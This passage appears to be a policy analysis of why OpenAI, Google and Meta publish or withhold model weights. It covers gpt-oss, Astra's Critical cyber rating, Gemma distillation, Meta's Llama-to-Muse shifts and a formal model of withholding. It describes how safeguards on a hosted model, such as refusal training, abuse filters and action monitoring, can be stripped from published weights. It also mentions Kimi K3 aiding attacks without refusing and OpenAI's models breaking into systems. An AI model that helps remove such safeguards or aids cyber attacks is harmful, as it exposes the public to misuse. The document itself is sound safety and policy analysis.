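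DeepSeek's R1 put more pressure on OpenAI in January 2025. When asked on Reddit about releasing weights, Altman wrote that he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history". In the full answer, which Willison reproduced, he added that not everyone at the company agreed and that a new open-source strategy was not its highest priority. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had earlier argued that Chinese firms would use its technology to improve their own models. That argument weakened once Chinese companies had strong open models of their own.

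At the end of March OpenAI announced that it would publish an open-weight reasoning model within months, according to Reuters' *OpenAI plans to release open-weight language model in coming months* (2025). Willison (2025) quoted its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, as saying that start-ups and developers wanted to fine-tune models, control their speed, run them on their own premises and keep full control of their data. An OpenAI researcher said that most of the company's customers already used open models (Heath, *OpenAI releases a free GPT model that can run on your laptop*). If so, an open model from OpenAI would mostly replace other companies' open models, and OpenAI would lose few sales.

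### What OpenAI gave away

OpenAI released both models on 5 August 2025 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The table gives the details from OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025).

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Memory needed | Closed model with similar scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 80 GB | o4-mini |
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 billion | 3.6 billion | 16 GB | o3-mini |

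The models are small enough to be practical to run. OpenAI stored most of the weights in a format that takes about half a byte per parameter, so the larger model occupies roughly 60 GB and fits on one data-centre chip. The smaller one runs on a good laptop. By contrast, Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for Kimi K3, as Commey notes, so most people who can download it can't run it themselves.

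OpenAI reported that gpt-oss-120b matched or beat its small reasoning model o4-mini in competitive programming, general problem solving and tool use, and beat it on health questions and competition mathematics. It also reported that gpt-oss-20b matched or beat o3-mini, another of its small reasoning models, on the same tests. OpenAI declined to compare either model with Chinese open models, according to *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025).

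The stronger gpt-oss model was about as good as o4-mini, a smaller and cheaper companion to o3, OpenAI's main reasoning model at the time. On 7 August, two days after releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI launched GPT-5 as the flagship of a new generation. The gpt-oss models also handled only text, and OpenAI advised customers who wanted images, built-in tools or easy integration to keep using its paid service. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called the open models "complementary to the other products that we release".

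OpenAI also disclosed few of its methods. According to Goldman, Dylan Patel, who founded the research firm SemiAnalysis, observed that OpenAI had used only publicly known components in the architecture. The download must include the router, because nobody can run a mixture-of-experts model without it. That makes it hard to accept the claim in Goldman's article that the routing mechanism, which OpenAI did not describe, is a crucial secret. The valuable secrets are the training data and recipe, which OpenAI did not publish.

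Rivals still gained from the release because, as Interconnects' *gpt-oss* points out, the licence lets them train their own models on gpt-oss's answers. The model also shows its full chain of thought, the working it writes before an answer, whereas OpenAI's paid models showed only a summary. OpenAI says it trained gpt-oss with techniques informed by o3, so those answers may carry some of the benefit of OpenAI's private methods. But DeepSeek had already released R1, which also shows its full reasoning, under a similarly permissive licence.

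### No stronger successor

OpenAI's one clear follow-up was gpt-oss-safeguard, which it described in its *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (October 2025). The company further trained the two gpt-oss models to label content according to a written policy, such as a website's rules on harassment. This helps with moderation but does not make a better general model.

In April 2026 OpenAI still described gpt-oss-120b on Hugging Face as its most advanced open model. OpenAI's website lists no open-weight language model released between 9 July and 4 November 2026, even though OpenAI signed the open letter in favour of open weights in that period. It could have released one between April and 9 July, but that is unlikely. In late August, OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* still used gpt-oss-120b to measure the company's own inference chip.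 An open model suits that purpose because other chipmakers can run the same one.

At the end of 2025, the two gpt-oss models together had about as many monthly downloads as all of DeepSeek's models or all of Mistral's, according to Interconnects. Scientists used them much less. Nvidia and then Amazon have since overtaken OpenAI as the maker of the best American open model. The gpt-oss models are now sixteen months old, and their main attraction is their size.

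Publishing a model as strong as today's best open ones would probably cost OpenAI more in lost sales than gpt-oss did. Models such as Kimi K3 can do coding work that customers now pay for. A free model of that strength would first put pressure on OpenAI's cheaper products, such as GPT-6.1 Sol, which it introduced in September and advertised as nearly as good as its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, at a fifth of the token price.

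### Safety as a ceiling on release

OpenAI's safety tests also limit what it can publish. Lin and Wu report in *OpenAI delays open-weight model as Chinese rivals close in* that Altman postponed gpt-oss in July 2025 to allow more safety tests. A delay makes more sense for an open model than for a closed one because, as OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges, the company cannot add new protections or revoke access after publishing the weights.

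OpenAI's main test measured how dangerous gpt-oss could become if a skilled attacker retrained it for harm. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI's researchers trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared them with open and closed models. Even these versions did worse than o3, which OpenAI rated below its "High" level of danger in both fields. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. Three independent groups of experts reviewed the method, and OpenAI says the findings informed its decision to publish the model.

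This test was demanding in that few attackers have training tools as good as OpenAI's. But it covered only two fields, and OpenAI was judging its own product. It also measured only what people could do with the model in mid-2025, and the weights will still be available when people have better training methods or better software to connect them to.

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with two limits, and the model was below both. The first is fixed, whatever other companies do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, forbids deploying a model that reaches the High level until the company has sufficiently minimised the risk. The second is relative to the models already available, so it rises whenever somebody publishes a stronger one. The two limits can therefore lead to different decisions about the same model.

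### Why OpenAI could not publish Astra

The two limits matter much more now that OpenAI's models are better at hacking. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the level above High. A model counts as Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. In expert tests, Astra found new flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and built working attacks from them.

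OpenAI released Astra two days later, but only through its own services. Most of the safeguards OpenAI relied on work only when a company stands between the user and the model.

| Safeguard for Astra | What would happen if OpenAI published the weights |
|---|---|
| Training to refuse harmful requests | Users could train it away |
| Automatic filters for cyber abuse | Users could run the model without them |
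| Stricter limits for high-risk accounts | There would be no accounts to limit |
| Advanced cyber work for selected testers and defenders only | Everyone would have access |
| Monitoring that stops unauthorised actions | Users could switch it off |

Refusal training is the only safeguard that comes with the weights, and it isn't enough even on a hosted service. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI still needs its other safeguards to deal with the requests Astra doesn't refuse.

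*Path to Astra* does not discuss open weights. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk from a Critical model, and OpenAI has no such safeguards for downloadable weights, so it couldn't publish Astra's weights without breaking or changing its policy. It could try to train a version without the dangerous skills, as it did in part for gpt-oss by removing some harmful material on biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. This would be harder in cybersecurity, because finding a flaw to attack a program takes much the same skill as finding it to fix the program.

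During development, OpenAI also isolated Astra more strictly and encrypted saved copies of the model, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). These precautions protect against theft and a model acting without permission, so they would matter even if OpenAI never intended to publish anything.

Safeguards on hosted models can also block legitimate users. OpenAI acknowledged that the limits on Astra would stop some agencies and businesses from doing legitimate work on their own security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Some of them could turn to a weaker open model instead.

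### How far open models trail in cyber capability

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated in July 2026 that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capability. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

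The two ends of the estimate come from different kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, China's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives the network result less weight because it had only a few such simulations. The simulations also had no active defenders, so they don't show how the models would do against a well-run company.

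A weaker model can still attract attackers if it is cheap. At advertised prices, a long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could afford about seventy runs with it for the price of one with Opus.

AISI may have slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get the best out of them. But the four-to-seven-month figure does not mean open models will match Astra within seven months, because the closed models in the comparison came out before two much stronger ones, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in April 2026. The Decoder reported that in a later test with its American counterpart, AISI found Kimi K3 better than GLM-5.2 at offensive cyber tasks but still far behind the leading American models. Kimi K3 also helped with the attacks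 without refusing.

### When withholding a model helps

Whether OpenAI's restraint makes anyone safer depends on who can get a similar model elsewhere. Commey's paper, first published in July 2026, models this mathematically with three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal weights, distil a closed model or use a foreign one. Defenders include the many people who maintain software, often with little money. Opportunistic attackers misuse a model only if it is easy to get.

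Each group waits a random time for an adequate substitute. The rate per year is λ_S for sophisticated attackers and λ_D for defenders, so their average waits are 1/λ_S and 1/λ_D years. A discount rate, ρ, gives later years less weight. It follows from Commey's formulas that the discounted time a group loses when a lab withholds its model is

1 / (λ + ρ).

With the paper's illustrative values (λ_S = 0.95, λ_D = 0.70 and ρ = 0.35), withholding delays sophisticated attackers by 0.77 years and defenders by 0.95 years. It delays defenders more than the attackers it is supposed to stop whenever λ_S > λ_D, which is the model's main condition.

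The condition alone can't tell a lab whether to publish. Opportunistic attackers have few substitutes, so they may gain almost the full benefit of a release. An attacker may also do more damage with a model than a defender can prevent with it, and the lab can never take the weights back. In the simplest version of Commey's model, publishing is better for society if

G > H / (λ_S + ρ).

Here H is the harm per year from sophisticated attackers once they have the capability. G is the net gain from publishing if those attackers already had a substitute. G includes the benefits to ordinary users and defenders, minus the harm from opportunistic attackers and from being unable to withdraw the model.

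Suppose, with invented numbers, that H is $1 billion a year, G is $500 million and ρ is 0.35. If sophisticated attackers need a year on average to find a substitute, withholding prevents harm with a present value of about $740 million, which is more than the $500 million it costs. If they need an average of four months, it prevents only about $300 million, so publishing is better. The two options are equal at about seven months. But if opportunistic attackers would do so much harm that G is negative, publishing is worse no matter how quickly sophisticated attackers find a substitute.

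Commey also compared four policies: hosted access only, early access for selected defenders followed by publication, immediate publication with removable safeguards, and immediate publication with few restrictions. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, immediate publication with removable safeguards was best in 43.6% of cases, early access for defenders in 31.3%, hosted access in 18.3% and immediate publication with few restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities that each policy is best. When Commey narrowed or widened the range of assumptions, the share for hosted access varied from 7.7% to 32.3%.

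In those results, how often hosted access was best depended more on the amount of opportunistic misuse than on the speed of sophisticated attackers. Hosted access was best in 2.5% of cases in the quarter of the range with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2% in the quarter with the most. As sophisticated attackers became faster, its share fell from 25.3% to 12.9%. How many less capable people would misuse a free model is therefore one of the most important questions, and a debate only about whether China already has the capability leaves it out.

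Giving defenders early access helps only if people install the resulting fixes in time. If defenders take two years on average to put protection in place and attackers need three months to find a substitute, a one-year head start succeeds about 11% of the time. OpenAI's programme for giving defenders access to Astra's advanced cyber skills resembles such a head start, except that OpenAI has not promised to publish the weights afterwards.

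The model has serious limits. Nobody has measured λ_S or λ_D, and AISI's lag can't replace them, since a state might steal an AI model before any open one catches up, while a small hospital might be unable to run an open one for years afterward. The model treats a substitute as either adequate or not, although GLM-5.2 may be good enough for some attacks and useless for others. It starts after a lab has built its AI model, so it leaves out how publication affects what rivals build next. It also assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently, which is false in the case that matters most for American labs, when a Chinese company publishes a strong model and both get access on the same day.

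The case for publishing is clearest when an equally capable Chinese model is already available to download. Even opportunistic attackers can use that model, and an American lab that withholds its own mostly sends legitimate users to the Chinese one. In July 2026, for example, Hugging Face's investigators used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to examine more than 17,000 recorded actions from the break-in by OpenAI's models. Withholding does more good when a model is far ahead of anything available, as Astra apparently is in cybersecurity. Even then, it helps only until another lab publishes something comparable or someone steals the model.

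OpenAI would face a hard decision over a model about as capable as GLM-5.2. Publishing the weights would add little to what attackers can already download, so the model would pass a relative test. It would probably fail an absolute test, because GLM-5.2 did about as well on AISI's short tasks as GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out in the month OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity. gpt-oss passed both tests, so its release doesn't show which one OpenAI would follow when they conflict. Following the absolute test would give OpenAI a safety reason to leave this part of the open market to Chinese developers, and OpenAI would also avoid competing with its own cheaper paid models.

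## Google's Gemma: small open models made from a closed one

Google has published open-weight models, called Gemma, since 2024 while keeping its flagship, Gemini, closed. Gemma models are small enough to run on a phone, a laptop or a single data-centre chip. Google builds them on research it already paid for when developing Gemini, so each one costs Google much less than it would cost a company starting from scratch.

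### Four generations

| Generation | First released | Parameters | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | February 2024 | 2 and 7 billion | Google's own terms |
| Gemma 2 | mid-2024 | 2, 9 and 27 billion | Google's own terms |
| Gemma 3 | March 2025 | 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion | Google's own terms |
| Gemma 4 | April 2026 | 2.3, 4.5, 12, 26 and 31 billion | Apache 2.0 |

The Gemma Team's *Gemma* (2024) recommended the first 7-billion-parameter model for graphics chips and Google's own AI chips, and the 2-billion one for ordinary processors and small devices. Gemma 4 covers a wider range. Its two smallest models run offline on phones and on the Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer, according to Google's launch announcement, *Gemma 4*. The 12-billion model, presented two months later, is for laptops (Lacombe and Martins, *Introducing Gemma 4 12B*, 2026). The 31-billion model needs 64 GB of memory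 at full precision and 19.2 GB after compression (Gemma Team, *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, 2026), so the full version fits on one data-centre chip and the compressed version on a good gaming card.

The largest Gemma has barely grown since 2024, from 27 billion parameters to 31 billion. Chinese developers have released much larger models, such as DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion.

Gemma 4 was still the newest generation in late November 2026, according to Google DeepMind's official documentation, *Google Gemma Open Models*. In December, Razzaq (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response* that CellGemma, a research model that predicts how cells respond to drugs, builds on Gemma 4.

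### From Google's terms to Apache 2.0

Google released the first three generations of Gemma under its Gemma Terms of Use. These allowed commercial use but prohibited uses on a list that Google could change, and they required users to impose the same rules on anyone who received a copy or a derivative. They also covered models trained to imitate Gemma's outputs. Developers had long criticised the terms, according to *Google Launches Truly Open Source Gemma 4*.

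Google switched to the permissive Apache 2.0 licence with Gemma 4 on 2 April 2026, and said it was responding to developers' feedback. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026), a post on its open-source blog, lists three benefits: freedom to modify the models, control over where they run, and clear legal terms. Developers could already run Gemma privately under the old licence, so the change mattered mainly for freedom to modify the models and legal clarity.

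Competition probably played a part as well, though Google does not mention it. OpenAI's gpt-oss and DeepSeek's R1 already had permissive licences, so a company choosing among free models had little reason to accept Google's extra conditions. Those conditions also did little to prevent misuse, because a criminal with a downloaded copy could ignore them.

Despite some headlines, the new licence does not make Gemma a fully open model. Google describes the training data only in general terms.

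### Learning from a larger model

When Google distils a model, it trains a small "student" to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" assigns to every possible next token. The original text gives only one continuation of "The doctor prescribed", but the teacher's probabilities cover many plausible drugs, so the student learns more from each token.

The Gemma Team's *Gemma 2* (2024) gives the quantity that training minimises, added up over the training text:

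−Σ P_T(x | c) log P_S(x | c)

Here c is the text so far, x runs over the possible next tokens, and P_T and P_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities. The sum is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

Google tested the method on a 2-billion-parameter model, training it on 500 billion tokens each time. The model averaged 60.3 on three benchmarks after ordinary training and 67.7 when it learned from a 7-billion-parameter teacher model. Training for longer is a poor substitute. *Gemma 2* notes that recent small models had needed up to 15 trillion tokens to improve on the best results by less than 1–2%.

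Google used distillation for two of the three Gemma 2 models and for every Gemma 3 model. The Gemma Team's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a shortcut that trains the student on only 256 of the teacher's roughly 262,000 probabilities for each token, sampling likely tokens more often. Google also found that a small teacher gave better results in short training runs but a large one was better in long runs, which favours companies that own very large models.

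Google has not named the teachers. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 probably learned from the 27-billion-parameter version, which Google trained from scratch. The largest Gemma 3 also had a teacher, and a Gemini model is the obvious candidate. Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.0 divide text into the same tokens, so a Gemma student can copy a Gemini teacher's probabilities directly. Google says it trained Gemma 4 similarly to Gemma 3, but the Gemma 4 report does not mention distillation. Recent Gemma models therefore probably learned directly from Gemini, though Google has not confirmed this. They certainly draw on the same research, since even the first Gemma used architectures, data and training recipes inspired by Gemini's.

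Google does not publish what Gemma costs, but a rough calculation shows why an extra model can be cheap. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, and running a model takes about two. The largest Gemma 3 learned from 14 trillion tokens, so its training took about

6 × 27 billion × 14 trillion ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the teacher is a flagship with 200 billion active parameters, which Google trained on 50 trillion tokens. Its training took about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. Running it over Gemma's 14 trillion tokens to get the probabilities takes another

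2 × 200 billion × 14 trillion ≈ 5.6 × 10²⁴ operations.

Training Gemma then takes about 13% as much computing as training the flagship did. Most of that goes to running the teacher model, and Google could reuse some of the teacher's output for the smaller Gemma models. A company without a flagship would have to train a teacher first or use somebody else's. Training Gemma still takes a lot of computing, and Google used 10,240 of its own AI chips for the largest Gemma 4.

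Having a stronger model also reduces the safety testing a weaker one needs. Google ran a shorter set of tests on Gemma 3, reasoning that a thorough evaluation of a more capable model often provides enough assurance about a less capable one. It added that Gemma 3 would have a "negligible effect" on overall risk because larger, powerful open models were already available. Google couldn't make either argument for a new Gemini flagship that was stronger than its other models and every open model.

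### Strong for its size

*Gemma 4 Technical Report* gives Arena scores as of 19 June 2026. The table shows some of them.

| Model | Arena score | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (closed) | 1508 | not given |
| GLM 5.1 | 1475 | 744 billion |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1460 | 1 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1456 | 1.6 trillion |
| **Gemma 4 31B** | 1451 | 31 billion |
| Qwen 3.5 | 1444 | 397 billion |
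| **Gemma 4 26B** | 1438 | 26 billion |
| **Gemma 3 27B** | 1366 | 27 billion |

A model d points ahead should win 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of its comparisons, so the largest Gemma should lose to GLM 5.1 about 53% of the time and to Claude Fable 5 about 58%. Every open model that Google listed above Gemma has at least 24 times as many parameters, so Gemma is very strong for its size.

Gemma is less impressive in absolute terms. It ranked 43rd among all models and eighth among the open ones Google listed, down from third when Google launched it eleven weeks earlier. Arena probably also understates the gap on hard tasks, since many of its questions are easy enough for both models to answer well. On Artificial Analysis's index, which includes more difficult tasks, at least one other American open model scores higher than Gemma.

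Google's Arena list leaves out Gemini, but scores on other tests show roughly how far Gemma trails it. On Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of very hard academic questions, the largest Gemma 4 scored 19.5% without search. Google reported 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro at its launch in November 2025. The gap was smaller on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, where Gemma scored 84.3% and Gemini 91.9%. Gemma 4 shares its underlying research with Gemini 3, but Google's current flagship generation is Gemini 4, so the gap is probably wider now.

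In an earlier comparison, Gemma 3 27B scored 89.0 on the MATH benchmark, close to Gemini 2.0 Pro's 91.8. On SimpleQA, a test made up of short factual questions, Gemma scored 10.0 and Gemini 44.3. Small models seem to retain problem-solving methods much better than large numbers of facts.

### What Google gains

Gemma helps Google get developers to build for Android. Apps they test with Gemma 4 will also work with Gemini Nano 4, the next version of the model Google builds into phones. Gemini's flagship is too large to run on a phone, so it couldn't serve this purpose. Keeping a phone model secret would be hard anyway, because its weights are on every customer's device and a determined owner might extract them.

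Google also sells computing to people who want to fine-tune Gemma or run it for many users. This gain is less certain, because other cloud companies can host the same weights without paying Google.

Gemma has reached many developers. Google counted 400 million downloads by April 2026 and more than a billion by 20 August (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026, *Inside the Gemmaverse*). That total excludes copies built into Android and Chrome, according to The Next Web's *Google says Gemma has passed a billion downloads*. But Google reported more than 100,000 derivatives on both dates, so the rise in downloads may overstate the growth in serious use. Lambert and Brand found that Gemma's share of new derivatives on Hugging Face stayed at about 10% in the year to March 2026, while Qwen's share grew.

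Researchers and public bodies use Gemma too. Yale and Google built a model on it that suggested a new approach to cancer therapy, and experiments in living cells then supported the idea. India's National Health Authority uses Gemma 4 to turn medical reports into standard digital records in an app with over 100 million downloads. Projects like these bring Google goodwill and working relationships, though it is hard to say how much money they bring in.

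Google loses some sales in exchange for these gains. At release, the largest Gemma 3 model scored 1338 on Arena, ahead of two of Google's closed models, the cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite (1308) and the older Gemini 1.5 Pro (1302). Some customers could replace a paid Gemini model with a free Gemma, but Gemini 2.0 Pro (1380) was still clearly better.

Publishing Gemini would make much less business sense for Google than publishing Gemma. Gemma already gives Google most of the benefits with phones, developers and researchers, so the gain from complements would rise only a little. The lost margin would be far larger, because Amazon and Microsoft could sell Gemini on their own clouds. The condition for when publishing pays therefore favours publishing the small models and keeping the large one closed. Google could sign the July 2026 letter in favour of open weights without changing that policy.

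### The Blackburn complaint

In late October 2025, Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to complain about Gemma. When asked whether she had been accused of rape, the model had produced a false allegation of sexual misconduct. Its answer tied the story to a 1987 election campaign, although her campaign was in 1998, and included links that did not support it. Blackburn called this defamation, not a harmless "hallucination", and told Google to shut the model down until the company could control it. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, had sued Google that month over false statements about him generated by its AI models.

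Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people can try its models without installing anything. The company said non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions there, and that it had never intended Gemma as a consumer product. Developers could still use Gemma through Google's programming interface, and anyone could still download the weights. By April 2026, a new generation of Gemma was available in AI Studio.

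Gemma 3's score of 10 on SimpleQA supports Google's point about factual questions. But a warning that a model is for developers does not help someone the model falsely accuses. Google's closed model, Gemini, also gets facts wrong, so such errors are not limited to open models.

In response to the complaint, Google restricted a service it ran but left the published weights available. On AI Studio, Google itself delivered the false statement to the user, which makes it an obvious target for a lawsuit. Responsibility is harder to assign when a stranger runs a downloaded copy. To win a case against Google, Blackburn would still have had to show that the company knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, the standard American law sets for public officials. Google took Gemma off the website without such a ruling.

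Publishing weights may make a developer harder to sue for any one answer, because other people run many of the copies. But the developer can't correct those copies after a complaint, and it couldn't obey an order to shut them all down. The immediate effect on Google was small, since Gemma was missing from one website for at most five months. A company that expected more serious complaints, or had less money for lawyers, might decide not to publish its weights.

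## Meta: from Llama to a closed model and back

Meta has changed its policy on weights twice. It published the weights of its Llama models from 2023 to 2025, withheld those of its new flagship, Muse Spark, in April 2026, and released those of a later version that October. Mark Zuckerberg ran the company and advertising brought in most of its revenue throughout, so neither can explain the changes. This makes Meta the nearest thing to a before-and-after test of what leads a company to publish weights, although its staff, spending and model quality also changed.

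| Model | Launched | Weights | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | February 2023 | For approved researchers | Non-commercial |
| Llama 2, 3 and 4 | July 2023 to April 2025 | Published at launch | Meta's own, commercial use allowed |
| Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | Closed | None |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August 2026 | Published at launch | Apache 2.0 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | August 2026 | Published on 15 October 2026 | Meta's own, with commercial limits |

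### Why Meta published Llama

Zuckerberg gave his reasons in July 2024 in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a letter that accompanied Llama 3.1. One was that Meta's business did not depend on selling access to models, so releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue, sustainability, or ability to invest in ...". *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models* cited this line a year later. In the formula for when publishing pays, M, the margin a company loses on access, was close to zero for Meta.

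He also wanted Meta never to depend on a competitor's platform. Apple's rules for iPhone apps had limited what Meta could build, and he did not want a closed AI company to have the same power. He expected Meta to gain when outsiders improved its tools, too. After Meta published designs for its servers and data centres, suppliers standardised on them, which Zuckerberg said had saved the company billions of dollars.

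Meta could have avoided relying on a rival by building its own model and keeping it private, so the argument about dependence is weaker than it looks. Meta needed to publish only if it wanted outsiders to improve Llama and the software around it. In an example with invented numbers, if Meta spends $10 billion a year running its models and outsiders find ways to cut this by 3%, publishing saves it $300 million a year. That is a good return for a company that doesn't sell access to its models, but a company that gave up a $1.5 billion margin on access would lose much more than it saved.

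Llama's licence protected Meta from its largest competitors. Most businesses could use and modify the models for free, but a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out needed permission, which Meta could refuse. Only a few companies, such as Google and Apple, are that big. The limit applied to the size of the company's whole business, while Amazon's limit for Ergo applies to selling the model as a hosted service. Until Llama 3.1, the licence also forbade using Llama's output to improve other language models.

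The strategy depended on Llama staying among the best free models. In January 2025, The Japan Times (2025) reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek was challenging that strategy with an open alternative that it said had cost far less to build. DeepSeek also used Llama as the starting point for two of the smaller models it released with R1.

### Llama 4 and the closed Muse Spark

Meta published Llama 4 in April 2025, and it disappointed developers. Critics alleged that its training data contained benchmark answers, which would have made its scores misleading. Meta denied the allegation. The company had finished training Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, but postponed its release because of poor internal results, according to CEO Insights Asia (2025).

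Zuckerberg then rebuilt Meta's AI work. In June 2025 Meta spent $14.3 billion on a 49% stake in Scale AI, which supplies training data, and made Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer. Meta offered researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. By July, senior staff at the new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, were discussing whether to drop Behemoth and build a closed model. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that Meta's position on open source was "unchanged".

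On 30 July Zuckerberg published a letter about superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people. In the text reproduced by VentureBeat, he wrote that it would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". On a call with investors the same day he gave a more commercial reason, saying that the newest models were becoming too large for most outsiders to run, so publishing them might mainly help competitors. He added that Meta would keep releasing some open models.

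Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 without publishing its weights, its size or its training methods. People could use it for free in Meta's apps, and selected partners could try it through an API. Meta said the new design matched the abilities of Llama 4 Maverick, released the year before, using less than a tenth of the training compute.

Spark was a good model, but it scored 52 on Artificial Analysis's index, against 57 for the best models from Google and OpenAI, and it was further behind in coding. By mid-2026 the Chinese open model Kimi K2.6 had scored slightly higher than Spark, though the two scores may come from different versions of the index. Many developers had built on Llama, and some worried that Meta had abandoned them. On the day of the launch, Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include new open models (Ars Technica, *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its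 first public model, Muse Spark*, 2026).

### Why Meta stopped publishing

Zuckerberg wrote that Meta closed its weights for safety, but that explanation fits later events poorly. Between April and October 2026, AI models, including Meta's, broke into real companies' systems during tests. This should have made a company that had closed its weights mainly out of caution more cautious, but Meta published the weights of a newer version of Spark. Safety may explain part of the delay, because Meta gave that version extra training to resist misuse before releasing it.

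Concern about helping rivals has more support, since Zuckerberg raised it himself and DeepSeek had built on Llama. But it can't have been a strong reason to withhold Llama 4 or Behemoth, because Chinese companies already had better open models and would have learned little from Meta's two. He was probably thinking of the stronger models that the new team was supposed to produce.

High costs increase the pressure on Meta to find new revenue, though they are not in themselves a reason to close its weights, because Meta has to pay for training whether or not it publishes. Reuters put Meta's planned spending on AI infrastructure in 2026 at up to $145 billion. Earning 1% of that each year from access would require a margin of $1.45 billion, almost five times the invented saving from outsiders' work. According to *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (Griffin and Wagner,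 2026), Meta's new team gave priority to models that the company could keep proprietary and charge for, so M was no longer close to zero, at least in Meta's plans.

Llama's weak return is the other half of the commercial explanation. Reuters wrote that Llama 4's poor reception forced the change in strategy. In *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’*, Nolan (2026) observed that Llama had given Meta influence over what developers built, while rivals earned more by selling access. That influence also depends on Llama's quality. With Qwen and DeepSeek ahead, fewer developers would improve Meta's tools, and C, the gain from complements, would shrink.

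So a company that falls behind has little to lose by publishing, but may also have little to gain. This is probably the best explanation of Meta's first reversal, because the benefits of publishing fell after Llama 4, just as Meta started to build something it hoped to sell. But the explanation relies on reporters' accounts and on guesses about what Meta expected, since nobody outside the company knows how much it thought Llama was worth.

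### Muse Glimmer and the August essay

Meta began publishing weights again on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a model for personal computers. Meta released the 30-billion-parameter model under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, as Davison (2026) reported in *Meta launches open AI model*. Meta compressed it from about 55 GB to under 20 GB, so it runs on a single consumer graphics card.

SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-weights Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) reports that Meta trained Glimmer on data generated by the closed Muse Spark models, then trained it further on long prompts, reasoning and agentic tasks. Google makes Gemma in a similar way, and the two companies have similar incentives. In Meta's own tests, Glimmer beat the Gemma and Qwen models closest to it in size on half of about two dozen benchmarks.

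Meta also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model. That was a much bigger step than publishing Glimmer, which only followed Google's policy. OpenAI and Google had published only models well below their flagships.

Zuckerberg explained the policy in a 6,500-word essay published the same day. In *The Future is for Everyone*, he rejects the idea that AI is so dangerous that only a few institutions should control it. He expects people to be safer if power is widely spread. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) quoted him as "more worried about centralization" than about the specific risks others discuss. He had also argued in 2024 that open models would keep power from concentrating. By 2026 this argument had become much more prominent, and it was less true that Meta didn't need to sell access to its models.

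The main weakness of this argument is that wide access doesn't require open weights. Meta could give billions of people a free chatbot and still control it completely. Open weights do more to spread power, since Meta can't take them back, but few people can run a model as large as Spark themselves. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, objected that Meta had no reason to think anyone could control superintelligence. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agreed with Zuckerberg that open models matter. But he told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*) that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's models.

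### What Zuckerberg asked of Washington

Zuckerberg wanted the government to make American open models more competitive rather than ban foreign ones. His requests and opinions on policy were these:

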